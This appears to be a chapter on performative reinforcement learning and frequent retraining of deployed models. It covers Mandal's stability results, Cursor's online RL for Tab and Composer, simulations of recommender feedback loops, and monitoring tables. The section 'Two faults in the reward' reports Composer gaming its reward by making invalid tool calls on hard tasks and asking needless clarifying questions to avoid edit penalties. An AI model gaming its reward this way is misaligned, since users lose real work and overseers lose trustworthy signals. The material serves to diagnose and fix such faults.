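Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allows a *mixture*, which draws a policy at random for each episode. A mixture is *globally stable* if no fixed policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture creates. Its gap is

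the best fixed policy's average value − the mixture's own average value.

Suppose the assistant asks 49% of the time in half its episodes and 50% of the time in the others. It solves 54.9% of cases when it asks 49% of the time and 45.0% when it asks 50% of the time, for an average of 49.95%. Any fixed policy would average 50% across the same two environments, only 0.05 points more than the mixture. But always asking 49% of the time would solve 54.9%, so a stable mixture can do much worse than an unstable policy.

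Mandal points out that the environment must also react to the policy drawn for that episode rather than to the mixture as a whole. Customers who form habits over weeks would react to the mixture, unless each drawn policy also stayed in use for weeks.

*Local stability* is a weaker requirement. It compares the same policies but weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, even if the alternative would visit it more or less often. In effect, a policy is locally stable if no small change to it would help.

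Mandal shows how to reach local stability with a method called Hedge. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of each action by

exp(step size × how often the policy visits the state × value of the action),

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The mixture gives equal weight to every policy deployed so far. This works in any environment, however abrupt its reactions, but the guarantee improves slowly. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, it takes about 35,000 deployments to bring the gap below a tenth of the highest possible value. At one release every five hours, that would take 20 years.

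A policy can also be locally stable and still incur a large loss. In Mandal's *survival chain*, a policy chooses between two actions at each of several steps and earns a reward only if it survives every step. One action is safe and the other is risky, and the environment always chooses which is which to minimize the deployed policy's chance of survival.

Mandal constructed an example with the AI model Fable 5 in which a policy chooses between two actions at each of ten steps. Each action is safe in one of two equally likely environments and carries a 20% risk of failure in the other. A policy that chooses each action half the time survives all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A mixture of policies very close to this one is locally stable, because changing the choice at one step gains almost nothing. But a policy that took the same action at all ten steps would survive for certain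 in one environment and 11% of the time in the other, for an average of 55%. Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in this example.

To get close to global stability, Mandal assumes a *bounded transition range*. For every possible policy, the transition probabilities must stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They can still jump within that range, and the rewards can change in any way. A version of Hedge without the weighting by visits then brings the gap down to a floor of at most

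γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this is 9, when the highest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is almost empty.

Some gap is unavoidable, since the survival chain produces one even for a learner who knows each environment exactly. Mandal proves a larger lower bound on the gap, γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), for learners who see only logged trajectories. With the same numbers, this bound is 0.011. But the proof covers only small logs, up to about 8,300 trajectories if there are 20 actions, so the bound might be lower with more data.

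### What a team can check

Coverage is the easiest condition to check, because a team can count the states and actions in the log. It can also keep a policy fixed for a while and see whether success rates still drift. If they do, customers may still be adjusting.

The sensitivity conditions are much harder to verify. Data from past releases can show that customers reacted strongly at least once, but it can't rule out a stronger reaction to an untried policy. A bound on the transition range is hard to verify for the same reason, since it must hold for every possible policy. The team can choose λ, but it can't know whether λ is large enough without knowing the sensitivity.

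The experiments do little to fill this gap, because they used small grids and a five-state simulation and involved no people. Mandal's 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The coding company Cursor first tried very frequent retraining on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

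0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make it only if p is above 25%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient. Without importance weights, the gradient is correct only for data from the current policy, so the data is slightly out of date after the first update. Cursor therefore releases each new version and collects fresh data within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main gain was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

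In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of automatic tests. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced them. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

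In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or confidence intervals. The first two measures resemble the user reactions that Cursor uses as rewards, so they are not an independent check on whether the code was better.

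### Two faults in the reward

Cursor's Composer model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training made failed attempts less likely and therefore made other outputs more likely, but it never penalized invalid calls because those examples had been discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

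The second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, an undone edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 45% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.10, so asking a question scores better even when the answer adds nothing. Composer's editing rate fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, rewarding hearts made follow-up questions rarer.

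Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use because users complain when a model cheats, so each attempt becomes a bug report. The argument is reasonable for faults users can see, but not for hidden ones like those in Kongsilp's airline conversations.

### Simulated loops in recommenders

Recommenders add another problem, because retraining can narrow what people choose as well as what the system offers. Researchers mostly study this in simulations.

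*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase data and found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening data from Last.fm and shows that whether individual variety increases depends on the comparison used. Simulated users took an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals.

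At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption. But when the probability of following a recommendation was held fixed, each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. A team that compared heavy and light users of recommendations on a single day would therefore think that recommendations broadened people's tastes, even though everyone's consumption was narrowing.

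The recommender may not cause all of the narrowing. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were items they had often chosen before and another 40% were generally popular, which could reduce variety by itself. This would also help explain why following recommendations more often changed the level of diversity but not its downward trend.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five rounds of retraining for recommenders that use language models. In the main test, users consumed everything the system recommended. Recommendations shifted further towards popular items over the rounds, and early mistakes persisted. One system guessed users' occupations from their film histories, and over 93% of its guesses were still wrong in the last round.

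On film data, one recommender's recall (the share of a user's actual choices that it found) fell by up to 6.2% over the five rounds, but rose by 23.7% when half of the recommended items were replaced with items people had actually chosen. Some improvement is unsurprising because the recommender was getting new information about its users, but the result suggests that a log needs some choices that the system did not make for people. Park and colleagues describe the version without real choices as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment.

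### Frequent or rare updates

| | Release every few hours | Release every few months |
|---|---|---|
| Match between log and policy | Close | Poor if the new policy differs a lot |
| Outcomes available for training | Immediate reactions | Returns, renewals and other late results |
| Customers' reaction | Mostly still to come | Mostly visible, if the policy stayed fixed |
| Checks before release | Automatic tests | Audits and live tests as well |
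| Main danger | Many small changes in a bad direction | One large change that the log doesn't support |

Frequent updates largely solve the problem of old data, but the environment still reacts to the policy. The updates resemble the small steps in the assistant example, which passed the best share and ended at the stable one. People may also take longer than a five-hour cycle to change their habits, in which case each log reflects their reactions to a mixture of recent versions. If the rewards are unreliable, frequent training spreads the errors sooner, as it did when Kongsilp's models trained every night on lessons they had judged themselves.

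Small changes can also accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each update lowers the editing rate by 0.2%. No single comparison would detect the change, but updating every five hours for 30 days would produce 144 updates and reduce the rate by a quarter. The team should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

A team can update different decisions on different schedules. It might update the assistant's wording daily, since customers react to an unclear sentence immediately, but change how often the assistant asks questions only every few weeks.

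### What to monitor each cycle

| Measure | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of each action, by type of case | Questions rise from 10% to 40% of billing cases |
| Missing outcomes, by action | 25% of questions have no outcome, but only 5% of answers |
| Average reward and audited success | Reward rises by 7 points while audited success stays flat |
| Diversity, for each user and overall | A few help articles replace most of the others |

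If the share of missing outcomes grows each cycle, the success rate among recorded cases can rise even if the assistant solves no more problems. With 60 successes, 15 failures and 25 missing outcomes, the recorded rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

To audit a random sample against true outcomes, as described earlier, the team needs about 800 cases in each of two periods for a change of five percentage points in the success rate to be twice its standard error. That is too many to audit in a five-hour cycle, so the team could pool a week's audits and stop releases if reward and audited success diverge.

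One simple measure of diversity is the *effective number* of items, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of use. Ten help articles used equally often have an effective number of 10. If one of them accounts for 91% of use and the others for 1% each, the effective number falls to 1.2. The team should calculate this for individual customers and for all customers together, because the two can move in opposite directions.

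The team should record each action's success rate separately, along with the share of cases in which the assistant used it. In the small-step example, the share of cases in which the assistant asks a question rises from 10% to 28% over two cycles, and the success rate of asking falls from 60.0% to 56.2%. With about 9,000 cases per cycle, that fall would be twice its standard error. The overall success rate is much less informative because its first decline, between the second and third cycles, is only 0.07 points, and the team would need over four million cases per cycle to detect it.

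The team would find the best share, 28%, by fitting a line to those success rates, provided nothing else affecting the rates changed between cycles.
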